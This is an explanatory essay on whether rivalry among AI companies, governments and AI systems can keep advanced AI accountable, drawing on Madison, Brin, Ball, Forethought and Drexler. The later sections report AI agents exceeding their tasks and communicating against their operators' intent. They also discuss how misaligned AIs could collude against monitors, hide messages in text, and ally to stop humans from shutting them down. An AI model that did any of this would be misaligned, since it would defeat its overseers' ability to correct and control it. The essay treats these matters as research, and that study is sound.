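# Can rivalry between powerful actors be relied on to keep advanced AI accountable?

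## What it means for rivals to hold each other to account

A few companies build the most capable AI systems. Governments regulate those companies, buy from them and compete with other governments over the technology. The systems themselves increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little human supervision. Outsiders have few ways to confirm what any of these actors will do with the power that AI gives them. One response is to look for actors who deserve trust. Another, much older than AI, is to assume that nobody deserves much trust and have powerful actors watch one another, so that each has something to gain from exposing or blocking the others' misconduct.

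Untrustworthy rivals can sometimes make each other behave in trustworthy ways. A defence lawyer does not have to care about the truth for cross-examination to expose a lying witness. But a courtroom has a judge, rules of evidence and two sides who cannot easily strike a private deal, and much of the disagreement about AI is over whether rivals in that field face comparable constraints.

### Accountability and mere competition

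*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability more narrowly than everyday usage, in which the word is praise for almost any well-run organisation. An actor is accountable to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office, when the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A company that publishes its safety tests is transparent, but without the possibility of consequences for a bad result, it is not accountable.

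Bovens allowed the consequences of being held to account to be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and to come from someone other than the forum that judges the conduct. Many ombudsmen, for example, cannot punish anyone but report to a parliament that can. Rivals are often in the same position, since a company cannot fine its competitor but can give evidence to an authority with that power.

Competition alone does not make rivals accountable to each other. A bakery that loses customers to a cheaper one suffers for it, but it explains itself to nobody, and it may have lost them because it spent more on hygiene. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) sets a stricter test: both sides must recognise a standard of conduct and the right of one side to judge the other by it. By this test, the European states of the classical balance-of-power system did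 not meaningfully hold each other accountable, although the threat of force constrained them. Grant and Keohane also distinguish accountability, which operates after an act, from checks and balances, which operate before it. Impeachment, for example, punishes an official for something already done, while a president's veto stops a bill from becoming law.

The word "check" can cover both cases, since a check is a power that lets one actor block, expose or penalise what another does. Actors are rivals when one's gain in power, money or standing tends to be another's loss. Rivalry can give someone a reason to use a check, but it does not give them the power to do so.

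### Madison's argument

The classic case for relying on rivals comes from the essays that James Madison and his allies published in New York newspapers to win support for the proposed United States constitution. Montesquieu had already written, in *Of the Laws Which Establish Political Liberty*, a book of his *Spirit of the Laws* (1748), that to prevent abuse, "power should be a check to power". He also saw that dividing power in name only could fail. Venice had separate bodies to legislate, execute and judge, but their members all came from the same nobility, so the bodies were almost a single power.

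Madison (1788) argued in *The Federalist 48* that experience had shown written limits on power to be badly overrated. Most of the American states had constitutions that set out what the legislature, the executive and the courts could each do, and their drafters had relied on these "parchment barriers". Virginia's constitution declared that the three departments should be separate, but it left judges and executive officers dependent on the legislature for their pay, and some of them for their jobs. Thomas Jefferson, who had governed the state, reported that the legislature was deciding cases that belonged to the courts and making a habit of directing the executive. In Pennsylvania, an official council that reviewed the constitution's operation in 1783 and 1784 found that the legislature had violated the right to jury trial, changed judges' salaries that the constitution fixed, and passed many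 laws without first printing the bills for the public to consider.

Madison observed in that essay that a legislature's powers were so broad and hard to delimit that it could hide its encroachments under complicated and indirect measures, which the other departments might not recognise as encroachments. He also thought that the members of Pennsylvania's executive, which was a committee, took unauthorised steps more freely because no one of them bore the responsibility, so dividing power among more people can make each of them bolder.

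Five days later Madison (1788), in *The Federalist 51*, turned to the remedy, which he built up in steps.

1. Each department needs a will of its own. Its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and should not depend on them for their salaries.
2. Each department needs the "constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the others. The means are legal powers such as a veto. The motive is the officeholder's own ambition, which the design ties to the rights of the office, so that someone defending a career also defends a boundary.
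3. The departments will not be equally strong, and no design can make them so. In a republic the legislature predominates. Madison's answer was to split it into two houses, chosen in different ways, and to strengthen the executive.
4. Society should contain so many different interests that a majority will rarely be able to combine for an unjust purpose.

Accountability between rivals does not require anyone to be good. Madison described it as a policy of supplying "by opposite and rival interests, the defect of better motives", and thought it could be found in private as well as public affairs.

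People who borrow Madison's argument tend to omit his proviso that dependence on the people was the "primary controul" on government, while rivalry between departments was one of the "auxiliary precautions". Voters could remove the ambitious men whom the design set against each other. Without voters, rivalry has to control the powerful on its own. Neither AI companies nor AI systems have an electorate. Rivalry between states has the same weakness because, as Grant and Keohane argued, there is no global public that could set and enforce common standards.

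Madison's own wording shows a second gap. An officeholder's ambition protects the rights of the office, but it protects other people only when a wrong done to them also encroaches on that office. Judges have reason to object when a legislature takes over their work, but if the judges and the legislature both find it convenient to mistreat some third group, neither loses anything by doing so. Madison needed his fourth step, the multiplicity of interests in society, to cover that case.

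### Three arrangements that people run together

Separation of powers means giving different functions of government to different bodies, so that important acts need more than one of them. Waldron (2013), in *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice*, distinguished it from the principle that power should not be too concentrated and the principle that power-holders should check each other. He argued that much of its value comes from making the state act in stages. Before the state does anything to a particular person, a legislature must have made a general rule and a court must have found that the rule applies. These stages are valuable even if the bodies get along well.

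A balance of power is a distribution of strength in which no actor can dominate the rest. The term describes how much power each actor has, not what each actor does. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) applies Madison's remark about parchment to AI and gives this kind of balance as the aim.

Market competition disciplines a firm through investors and customers, who can take their money elsewhere. Grant and Keohane pointed out that shareholders have little reason to object when a firm profits at the expense of outsiders, and customers may not object either if the product is good and the price is low.

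Three AI companies of equal size form a competitive market and a balance of power, but not a separation of powers, because each does the whole job alone and none needs another's consent to release a system. Madison's departments of government did need each other's consent, at least for laws and appointments. His argument therefore lends less support to a world of several strong AI companies than one might expect from how often it is quoted.

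### Four conditions for a check by a rival

Suppose two paint factories stand on the same river. The upstream one saves money by dumping solvent at night, while the downstream one pays to treat its waste. The second factory can act as a check on the first if four conditions hold.

- **It can detect the wrong.** It makes the same product, so it knows how much waste the process yields and what treatment costs. An inspector may know neither.
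- **It has a motive to act.** The polluter's savings let it undercut the honest factory's prices.
- **It has the power to act.** It can take its evidence to a regulator, and the regulator can impose a fine.
- **It keeps all three over time.** The check ends if the polluter buys its neighbour, learns to hide the solvent, or gets the regulator's budget cut.

Something close to this happens in practice. Barber, Giustiziero and Weschle (2026), in *Persuasion in the Political Marketplace*, studied fines that the US Environmental Protection Agency imposed on more than 8,000 facilities over 12 years. A senior enforcement official told them that some firms report their competitors' violations and urge the agency to act, because they dislike paying for compliance and then being undersold. Such tips leave little public trace, so the researchers used competitors' spending on lobbying the agency as a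 proxy. Where a facility's competitors lobbied more, the agency was more likely to fine it if it handled large amounts of toxic chemicals, and less likely if it handled small amounts. The effect varied with how easily competitors could learn about a facility and how strongly they competed with it, as one would expect if detection and motive both matter. The evidence is indirect, since lobbying does more than pass on tips, but the pattern suggests that rivals were giving the agency information.

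In this example, though, the rival supplies the detection and the motive, while the power comes from a public agency that doesn't sell paint. The agency is an outside overseer, meaning an auditor, regulator, court or evaluator that does not compete with those it judges. Even a successful check by a rival may depend on an outside overseer.

Political scientists reached similar conditions by studying governments. O'Donnell (1998), in *Horizontal Accountability in New Democracies*, asked why many countries with free elections, including most of Latin America, had such weak controls between one state body and another. He argued that such controls need agencies that have legal authority and are also "factually willing and able" to use it, and that a single agency can rarely do much without the support of courts and other bodies. He also wrote that presidents who regard these controls as a nuisance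 ignore them at first and later abolish, co-opt or neutralise them. This is a failure of the fourth condition, and examining a country's institutions at a single point in time would not reveal it.

### Collusion, capture and the collective action problem

Collusion is cooperation between actors who are meant to check each other, at the expense of those whom the check protects. Change the example so that both factories dump solvent and each can prove it of the other. A fine costs a factory 3, and a factory whose competitor pays a fine gains 2 in extra sales. Measured against a year in which both keep quiet, the payoffs are these:

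| | B keeps quiet | B reports A |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps quiet** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −3, B: +2 |
| **A reports B** | A: +2, B: −3 | A: −1, B: −1 |

A does better by reporting whatever B does. It gets 2 instead of 0 if B stays silent, and −1 instead of −3 if B reports. B faces the same choice, so in a single encounter each reports the other and the public learns about the solvent. But both factories would prefer mutual silence. If they meet year after year, each can threaten to report the other in return. A factory that breaks the truce then gains 2 once and loses 1 in every later year, so staying silent is better when the chance of the relationship lasting another year exceeds two in three. The factories can collude this way without meeting or signing an agreement, which makes the collusion hard to prove.

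The truce between rivals depends on shared guilt, because a factory that follows the rules has no report to fear. Erica Plambeck and Terry Taylor studied manufacturers that test each other's products. Plambeck said no competitor exposed Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests because the carmakers "were all violating the standard in a common manner" (Smith, 2018). A non-governmental organisation uncovered it. Manufacturers may also keep quiet because a common supplier is at fault, or because a scandal would hurt the whole product category. Grant and Keohane reached the general point from their study of networks of government officials, whom they expected to collude rather than constrain each other unless the parties differed from one another.

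Capture occurs when an overseer comes to serve the actor it oversees. In an early example of how this can begin, Virginia's judges depended for their living on the legislature they were supposed to restrain. A modern regulator may hope for a job in the industry or rely on it for technical knowledge. Contact with industry does not always lead to capture. Barber and colleagues found that a firm's own lobbying had no significant effect on its own fines. But they studied how rules are enforced, and other research has found plenty of corporate influence over how agencies write them.

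A collective action problem can stop rivals from holding each other to account even when there is no secret truce or compromised official. Suppose ten firms downstream each lose 1 a year to the dumping, and proving the case would cost 4. Together they lose 10, so the case is worth bringing, but no single firm will spend 4 to save 1. Each waits for another to go first, and they will wait longer if the polluter can retaliate against whoever complains.

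Preventing collusion conflicts with solving the collective action problem, because the first requires keeping watchers from cooperating with those they watch, while the second requires getting watchers to cooperate with each other. When every actor is both watcher and watched, as with a handful of AI companies, they can use the same channel to coordinate oversight or to collude.

### Where AI rivals could check each other

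The four conditions look different in each kind of rivalry that people hope will restrain AI. Companies can test each other's products and have the expertise to find faults, but they can rarely impose a penalty themselves. A government can legislate, prosecute a company or cancel its contract, while the company can refuse to supply a system the government has come to depend on. States watching other states may have strong motives and large intelligence services, but no court above them can compel a great power. When one AI system monitors another, "motive" refers to whatever behaviour training has produced, and two copies of one model may overlook the same fault.

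People who favour relying on rivalry think the four conditions already hold in enough of these arenas, or that good design can make them hold. They conclude that no single company, government or AI system has to be trustworthy. Their opponents expect the rivals to cut corners, collude, share blind spots or fall too far behind the leader to restrain it. They would rely more on outside overseers or on agreements among the rivals to slow down.

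## The case for checking power with power

### Brin's proposal for rival AI systems

David Brin, a physicist and science fiction writer, came to AI from a long-standing interest in how societies restrain powerful people. In *Disputation arenas* (Brin, 2000), he described science, courts, democracy and markets as arenas that use human competitiveness instead of suppressing it. A scientist can build a career by refuting a colleague's theory, and a lawyer earns a fee by challenging the other side's case. He later added sport to the list. In a podcast interview with the engineering company Jacobs (2023), he said sport shows how the whole method works, because tight regulation keeps cheating low enough for the contest to continue.

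He contrasts these arenas with moral instruction. In a series of blog posts on AI that includes *Contemplating life* (Brin, 2024), he argued that priests and gurus have preached good behaviour for at least 6,000 years, but have mostly influenced people who already meant to behave well and almost never changed the conduct of predators. In his account, reciprocal accountability did change it over the past 250 years or so, because powerful people had to compete with each other in a society open enough for victims to denounce them.

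Brin expects built-in ethical rules for AI to fail in the same way. He wrote a novel that completes Isaac Asimov's Foundation series, which is set in a world where robots are programmed with laws against harming people. Writing it convinced him that very intelligent beings under such laws become lawyers and interpret the laws to let them do as they like. He told Jacobs that just as someone facing a clever lawyer hires another one, people will need AI systems on their side, because no human will be fast enough to see through an advanced AI's schemes.

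He has little more faith in agreements among rivals to limit or slow their work for the sake of safety. Metro Silicon Valley's *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, an excerpt from his 2026 book *AiLIEN MINDS*, describes the one scientific moratorium that he thinks worked, a pause in genetic engineering in 1975. The laboratories were few and knew one another, and their governments supported the pause. AI has too many developers who expect enormous profits or work in secret, and he thinks a pause that researchers resented would drive talent to the developers working in secret.

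His alternative is to turn AI systems into rivals. Brin (2023), in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, summarised the scheme behind an essay he had just published in *Wired*, "Give Every AI a Soul – or Else":

1. The most capable AI systems get incentives to become distinct individuals. They cannot be rivals if one company or government controls them, if they copy themselves without limit, or if they merge into a single system.
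2. Each earns rewards for exposing the faults of the others. The rewards could be memory, processing time or access to resources in the physical world.
3. Systems that become more capable and also behave benevolently get to reproduce, by splitting into smaller systems that can still compete fairly.

In his example for Jacobs, an AI that uncovers another AI's plot against humanity receives a quadrillion cycles of supercomputer time, which it uses to look for more plots.

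In *Claude answers GPT re ailien minds*, Brin (2026) published a summary of his book by the AI model Claude and called the summary accurate. According to that summary, AI systems need persistent, trackable identities so that they can gain and lose reputations, and the disputation arenas become formal proceedings in which AI systems, and proposals for governing them, have to withstand organised attack. Brin would also require every AI agent to have a unique digital licence, according to Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026). He intends these measures to outlast human supervision, and wrote in *ChatGPT attempts to summarize and review my new book* (Brin, 2026) that AI systems should have incentives to hold each other accountable "even after the corporations and governments lose control".

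*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal article, starts from the problem that a court cannot assign liability for an AI agent's actions until someone establishes which agent took them. It proposes an "algorithmic corporation" that humans would own and AI systems would run. The corporation could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The AI systems running it would have reason to share its resources only with systems that have the same goals. The article therefore predicts that each corporation would become a persistent entity with coherent aims, able to respond to the threat of a lawsuit.

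A reader of Brin's blog pointed out that a human runs on their own hardware, but an AI may not. One company can run thousands of copies of a model on the same machines. Licence numbers would distinguish the copies but would not give them different interests. Brin's proposal depends on those differences, whereas other designs, such as Eric Drexler's, have untrusted AI systems check each other without relying on a sense of self.

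Of the four conditions for a check by a rival, Brin argues best for detection. If anyone can catch an advanced AI in a subtle deception, it is most likely another advanced AI. His rewards are meant to supply the motive, though rewarding accusations also rewards false ones unless a competent judge examines them. Power is harder to secure, because somebody has to own the computers, hand out the processing time and cut off offenders. The victims in Brin's historical examples could vote, sue and testify. But if companies and governments have lost control, the AI systems will hold that power themselves, and nothing in the scheme requires them to use it on people's behalf.

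Brin doesn't claim that the arrangement would police itself. When a reader wrote that competitive games need rules and referees, he agreed "at all levels". He also expects some AI systems to cheat, and adds that "there comes a point when you must trust your children", which is a large concession because his scheme is designed to make trust unnecessary. Elections, literacy and professional courts spread over the same centuries as the rivalries he praises, so we can't tell from that history how much rivalry achieved without them.

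### Ball's balance of power

Dean Ball is concerned more with who in society ends up holding power than with how AI systems behave towards each other. He heads strategic futures at OpenAI and was previously a senior adviser on AI in the White House science office, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). His August 2026 essay appeared on OpenAI's blog with a notice that the views were his own. Ball starts by observing that rulers have always needed the cooperation of many people, and may stop needing it once machines can supply both force and revenue.

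He does not conclude that power should be scattered as widely as possible. He points out that the American founders borrowed their metaphors from Newton, and that in a solar system moons orbit planets and planets orbit a sun, rather than matter being spread evenly. The balance of power he wants rules out domination by a small group as well as by one actor. Power is too dispersed for this balance if any malicious person can easily harm thousands or millions of others, and too concentrated if people lack broad access to AI and control over how they use it, or if one or a few companies control the economy.

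His six principles are meant to guide the search for that balance:

- People should keep their autonomy and opportunity in using AI, even at some cost to security and economic growth.
- That autonomy depends on people being responsible for their own misuse of the technology.
- A small but serious class of risks requires collective action, which should be as narrow and modest as possible.
- Where it can, law should strengthen individuals and small organisations instead of centralising power.
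- Human institutions should keep the leading role in world affairs, even if they change until they look alien to us.
- When an AI system takes a high-stakes action that affects bystanders' bodies or property, it must be possible to trace the action to a responsible person or a human-controlled organisation. In many other settings people should be free to use AI anonymously.

Ball admits that these principles conflict with each other and that decentralisation does not solve every problem. His example is an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which AI agents went beyond their assigned tasks and built on one another's discoveries in ways their operators had not authorised. He also concedes that no single company, industry or society can settle these questions. A later essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), predicts that much AI policy will emerge during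 a series of overlapping emergencies, which are poor conditions for designing a constitution.

The sixth principle would help with detection, although anonymity limits how much. Spreading capability widely would give more actors the power to resist. Ball, like Madison, relies on the tendency of people and organisations to seek power to supply the motive. But Madison tied ambition to offices, and Ball has not yet described an equivalent, so it is unclear who would object if a strong government and a strong company found it convenient to cooperate at the public's expense.

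Ball leaves the fourth condition, that the check must last, almost entirely open. A company with the best AI may be able to use it to build a better one. His planetary metaphor obscures this problem, because a planet does not grow heavier by being ahead of the others. He offers his essay as the start of a research programme with "many more questions than we have answers", and he argues more convincingly for the goal than for any means of reaching it.

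### One AI project or several

Some proposals would centralise the West's efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. In practice, that would mean one American project with heavy government involvement. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note, compares this plan with keeping several projects.

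Competition gives AI companies reason to scrutinise each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference. Merging Western companies' efforts into a single project would destroy these benefits. It would also stop the companies from racing each other and neglecting safety to save time, but Forethought suggested that this gain might be modest, because teams inside one project could still race and regulation could slow several projects without merging them.

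If the United States pooled its computing power, it might extend its lead over China in AI, and a longer lead would make it easier to slow down when the systems become dangerous. But China might centralise in response, or try to hold the United States back by blockading Taiwan. It would also be hard to pause a project that politicians had promoted to the public as a way to beat China.

It is also unclear whether a single project would be more secure than several. It would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government protection. But it would also be a more valuable target and might attract serious attacks sooner. If it grew large enough, its extra staff and buildings would give spies more ways in.

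Forethought opposes a single AI project mainly because it would concentrate power. It argues that few people outside the project would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. The project's leaders could more easily build secret loyalties into its AI, meaning hidden dispositions to serve a particular person or group. No competitor would force them to sell their best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. The project would also grow closer to the government, because it would not have to share the president's attention with rival companies. Its designers could include safeguards, such as limits on lobbying or a right for other companies to adapt and sell its models. Forethought objects that the project could abandon these policies once it was powerful enough, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling to survive.

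Forethought therefore judged centralisation "probably net bad", but stressed that the question was very unclear and that the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement is larger than the difference between the two arrangements. It would reconsider if the government could secure one project but not several, if regulation could not reduce racing between Western companies, or if China did not speed up in response to a merger. It would also count in favour of centralising if someone produced a convincing design for a single project that shared its services and could not stage a coup, or proved that a merger was inevitable.

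A later post for Forethought's newsletter, *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Routes that involve an AI company's leader alone add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The two largest routes are a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company, and an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI. These are largely gut estimates with wide ranges, but they suggest that the check between companies and governments matters most when a company's leader acts alone, and that it fails when the two join forces.

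Critics of the original comparison objected that it sets aside the possibility that AI systems take over. Forethought put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, whose goals differ from those its makers intended, below 10%. It acknowledged that many others' estimates were higher and that it had not modelled the trade-off. But the worry about concentrated power assumes that some group of people controls the AI, and if nobody does, the number of companies in the market matters much less.

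Several projects also mean several chances to build an AI that escapes control. If each of *n* projects independently has a probability *p* of doing so, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At 5% each, four projects carry a combined risk of about 19%. The gap between one project and four shrinks if all four would make the same mistake, or if a merged project would be more reckless than the separate ones. Treating any single escape as a catastrophe also assumes that the other projects' AI systems cannot contain the escaped one. Brin would expect them to contain it. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether attackers have the advantage over defenders when AI systems are about equally strong.

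Forethought's comparison gives good reason to think that several projects would detect misconduct better than one, since more independent experts would know what to look for. But it does not establish that rivals would report what they found, because they may have the same faults or prefer the same lenient rules. There also might not be several projects for long. To stop the leading project from pulling away, Forethought suggested outside oversight of how that project trains and uses AI, and a duty to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The leader might also have to sell competitors the full trained models it had built with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. The government would largely have to enforce these measures, and its closeness to a single project was one of Forethought's reasons for wanting several.

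## The case that untrusted AI systems can check each other

Brin would give rival AI systems identities, reputations and a stake in the future. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his books on nanotechnology, would rather build systems without any of these. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that a group of AI systems can give reliable answers even if nobody can trust any one of them, as long as people carefully choose the systems and how they are connected.

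Drexler was answering the common objection that people can't check the work of a system much smarter than they are, and that a second such system asked to check it might conspire with the first. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) traces his answer back to about 1990, when the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish it.

### Dividing the work

Suppose a city wants to protect itself from floods. One powerful AI system could design the defences, choose between the designs, manage the construction and report on its own progress. If it had a hidden aim, it could pursue that aim at every stage. Drexler would split the job into four tasks:

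- **Proposing.** Several AI models compete to write plans and to criticise the plans of the others.
- **Choosing.** People pick a plan, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems and explain the options.
- **Carrying out.** Specialised agents do the work in small steps and compete to deliver reliable results on time and on budget.
- **Overseeing.** Other specialised systems monitor spending, progress and compliance with the law. They report to people, who can revise the plan.

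Large human organisations already work roughly like this, and they achieve things no single member could. The design is a separation of powers, because no system can take a plan from proposal to completion alone. It doesn't need a balance of power, so the systems can differ greatly in strength.

The operators of the arrangement pick the AI systems in it, decide what each one sees, and can replace any of them. The design could therefore make AI systems accountable to their operators, but it does nothing to make the operators accountable to anyone else. Drexler accepts that well-behaved AI would not be enough for safety, because the people who deploy it may be incompetent or malicious. He proposes strong defences against whatever such people build.

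### What helps AI systems collude

Drexler asked what would make collusion a losing strategy even for a completely selfish system. In 2025 he listed six conditions that help actors collude, each with an opposite that makes collusion harder.

1. **Numbers.** A deception that needs two systems to keep quiet is easier to arrange than one that needs fifty. A designer can use many competing systems.
2. **Tolerance of defectors.** Some plots survive if a few members drop out, while others fail as soon as one member talks. A designer can let any single critic expose a deception.
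3. **Similarity.** Systems with the same history and objectives can predict each other and tend to want the same things. A designer can use systems with different histories and reward some of them for finding fault with others.
4. **Communication.** Plotters who can talk freely can agree on a plan. A designer can give each system only the few channels that its task requires.
5. **Repetition.** Actors who can see what the others did, and expect to meet again, can keep a truce like the one between the two paint factories. A designer can use fixed models that carry no memory from one problem to the next, so that each decision stands alone.
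6. **Shared knowledge.** Plotters need to know that the other five conditions hold, and that their partners know it too. A designer can tell each system what it needs for its task and little about the wider situation.

The fifth condition puts Drexler at odds with Brin. An AI system can earn a reputation only if others meet it repeatedly and observe its conduct, but the same conditions can allow a truce between wrongdoers to last.

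Drexler adds that engineers have reasons besides safety to prefer the conditions that hinder collusion, because competing proposals and independent critics improve answers, and fixed models give stable results. If he is right, safety doesn't require giving up much performance, so the check is more likely to last.

Some of these conditions would be hard to maintain. *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies* includes an exchange with the researcher Adam Jermyn, who doubted that anyone could restrict communication between models that work over the internet. Jermyn also noted that language models share a great deal of knowledge because they learn from much the same text. Drexler replied that such examples show only that some arrangements would fail. Isolation has since proved difficult in practice. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra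 and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated with each other although their operators meant to keep them apart.

Another critic questioned whether large numbers hinder collusion at all. The critic noted that dictators purge their inner circles to keep them small, because a rebel in a large circle can more easily gather enough supporters for a coup. Large numbers hinder collusion only when a few defectors can ruin it, however. A coup can succeed without everyone's support, while a deception that any AI critic can expose needs every AI critic to stay silent.

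### What many critics can catch

Suppose one system hides a flaw in the flood plan to serve its own ends later, and a report from any one of *n* critics is enough to stop the plan. If each critic independently reports the flaw with probability *p*, the flaw survives only if every critic misses it or keeps quiet, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Chance that each critic reports the flaw | 1 critic | 5 critics | 10 critics | 20 critics |
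|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 30% | 70% | 17% | 2.8% | 0.08% |
| 50% | 50% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

The last four columns show the percentage chance that the flaw survives. If each critic fails to report it seven times in ten, a group of twenty would let it through less than once in a thousand times. This calculation is the mathematical basis for the hope that a reliable system can be built from unreliable parts.

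If the twenty critics are instead copies of one model, all given the same plan and instructions, they will share any tendency to overlook this kind of flaw or keep quiet about it. The flaw then survives 70% of the time, as it would with one critic. With five copies each of four different models, the twenty critics do only as well as four independent ones, and the flaw survives 24% of the time.

Even partial similarity among the critics makes a flaw much more likely to survive. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all twenty critics respond alike to the flaw, and that otherwise they judge independently. The flaw survives with probability 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.7<sup>20</sup>, or about 7.1%. That is nearly ninety times the figure for fully independent critics, and adding more critics cannot bring it below 7%. A correlated failure occurs when several checkers miss the same flaw because they are alike.

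Real copies of a model do not always give the same answer, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. This randomness helps when a critic misses something through bad luck, but much less when its training has left it with a blind spot. Drexler agrees that copies need special care and would assign the roles of proposer and critic to different systems. But companies have a strong incentive to use copies, because copying a model is much cheaper than training a new one. A discussion titled *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected* notes that all the copies of ChatGPT are identical.

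The formula also leaves out false alarms. If each of twenty critics wrongly objects to a sound plan 5% of the time, 64% of sound plans will draw at least one objection. People then have to tell good objections from bad ones. They may manage this even when they could not have found the flaw themselves, because checking a specific objection is usually easier than searching a whole plan. If they can't, they have to either reject most plans or start ignoring the critics.

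The calculation's most doubtful assumption is that *p* stays the same whatever the critics stand to gain. If every critic does better by keeping quiet, twenty very different critics might all do so for that same reason.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, objected when Drexler presented his case on an online forum in 2022. He considered a case in which twenty systems much smarter than people would all do better by cooperating than by betraying each other. Even if a designer had made betrayal look like the only sensible choice, Yudkowsky thought it hubris to expect that none of the twenty would find an alternative, since they would be much better than the designer at finding one.

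Yudkowsky suggested that each system could consider the range of minds the others might have, estimate how likely those minds are to cooperate, and cooperate if the estimate is high enough. People cannot join this bargain because they can't model the systems well enough. If they could, he argued, they would not need an elaborate arrangement of many systems, because they could negotiate with a single AI or build one they knew would cooperate.

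Yudkowsky granted that weaker systems might fail to cooperate with each other, but he asked how anyone could use them to stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. He also thought that Drexler's design would teach AI systems the wrong things, because a system that hunts for deception has to think about other minds and how to deceive them. He preferred to build one system that thinks about a single engineering problem, with an alarm that stops the project if the system starts thinking about minds at all. He thought that plan was unlikely to work too.

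*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (Ruthenis, 2023) describes several ways in which hostile systems could reach an agreement:

- Better reasoners may come to reason in increasingly similar ways, so that each can predict what the others will decide without exchanging a word.
- Systems could inspect each other's code and agree to build a successor that pursues a weighted mixture of their goals.
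- They could hide messages in ordinary text, in phrasing too subtle for people to notice.
- They could simply negotiate with each other faster and more often than people can negotiate with any of them. Rival colonial powers hated each other but still made deals at the expense of the people they colonised, who were seldom in the room.

Hidden messages and fast negotiation both need a communication channel, which Drexler would restrict. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes practical obstacles to inspecting code. An AI system may lie about which code it is running, and there may be no explicit formula that captures its values. Coordination through similar reasoning is harder to block because it needs no channel. But it requires systems to predict each other very accurately, and nobody has shown that high intelligence alone makes different systems that predictable.

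### Why different goals are not enough

Yudkowsky argued that AI systems with conflicting goals can still have reason to cooperate, as long as their goals are not exact opposites.

Another participant in the discussion, whose comments Yudkowsky endorsed, explained why. Suppose two AI systems each want control of the world. If they fail to cooperate, people shut both down. If they cooperate, they defeat the people and toss a coin to decide which takes control.

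| Outcome | Exactly opposed goals: A, B | Merely different goals: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| A takes control | +1, −1 | 1, 0 |
| B takes control | −1, +1 | 0, 1 |
| People shut both down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| They cooperate and toss a coin (average) | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

If A and B have exactly opposed goals, B's victory is as bad for A as A's own victory is good. The coin toss is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 to A, which is no better than being shut down. Game theorists call this a constant-sum game because the two payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome, so no deal can make both players better off.

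If A and B merely have different goals, B taking control is no worse for A than nobody taking control. The coin toss is now worth 0.5 to A, and even a 1% chance of winning would be better for A than certain shutdown. Two systems with entirely different goals can therefore both gain by getting rid of the people who could switch them off.

A third participant objected that only one system could win in the end, so any such alliance would last only until one partner could overpower the other. People might also ally with one AI against another if they still have something to offer. But an alliance that breaks up after people have lost control does not help them.

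A designer could try to make the two systems exact opponents by rewarding the critic whenever the proposer loses. Yudkowsky doubted that current training gives anyone enough control over the goals a system ends up with. Writing down an opposite reward is much easier than making sure the trained system pursues only that reward, and a small shared interest, such as avoiding shutdown, is enough for both systems to gain from cooperating.

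### Stealing cookies

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, examined the problem earlier in *On heterogeneous objectives* (Christiano, 2015). In his example, two agents can each try to steal a cookie every day. A successful theft is worth 1 to the thief. If the other agent interferes, the thief loses 2 and the other agent gains 1. Since each agent gains by stopping the other, it seems that neither will ever steal a cookie.

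But the agents can reach the same kind of truce as the paint factories, where each lets the other steal. Each then gains 1 a day. An agent that breaks the truce gains 2 once and nothing afterwards, so it gains more by keeping the truce if the chance of another day is greater than one half.

Christiano tried to close the loopholes one at a time. If the agents meet only once, they might still make binding promises. If they can't make promises but can read each other's reasoning, they might change their own beliefs or policies to become reliable partners. If they can't do that either, each may still work out how the other thinks, or simulate it. He did not know how many more loopholes there were.

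Even so, Christiano did not expect all AI systems to collude, because of how developers train them. The usual method takes a model's situation as given and adjusts the model to score better in it. A version that stops the cookie thief scores 1 and one that holds back scores 0, so training favours interfering, even if holding back would have led to more cookies the next day. Christiano could cite a theorem that, under simplifying assumptions, the trained model does about as well over many rounds as any fixed alternative would have done in the same situations.

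Neural networks do not satisfy those assumptions. Christiano acknowledged that real training might produce an agent with its own aims, and that this agent could then collude to pursue them. He also agreed that anyone who combines agents with conflicting long-term goals should expect them to compromise with each other. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about whether the parts of an AI system have to be agents of that kind.

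### Drexler's answers

Drexler objected that Yudkowsky was talking about minds, while the range of possible intelligent systems is much wider. A language model that learned to predict text can be extremely capable without having goals that persist from one conversation to the next. A fixed model that answers one question and keeps no memory of it cannot return a favour or punish a betrayal. A critic whose only job is to find faults in a plan for a flood barrier has no stake in whether the city builds it.

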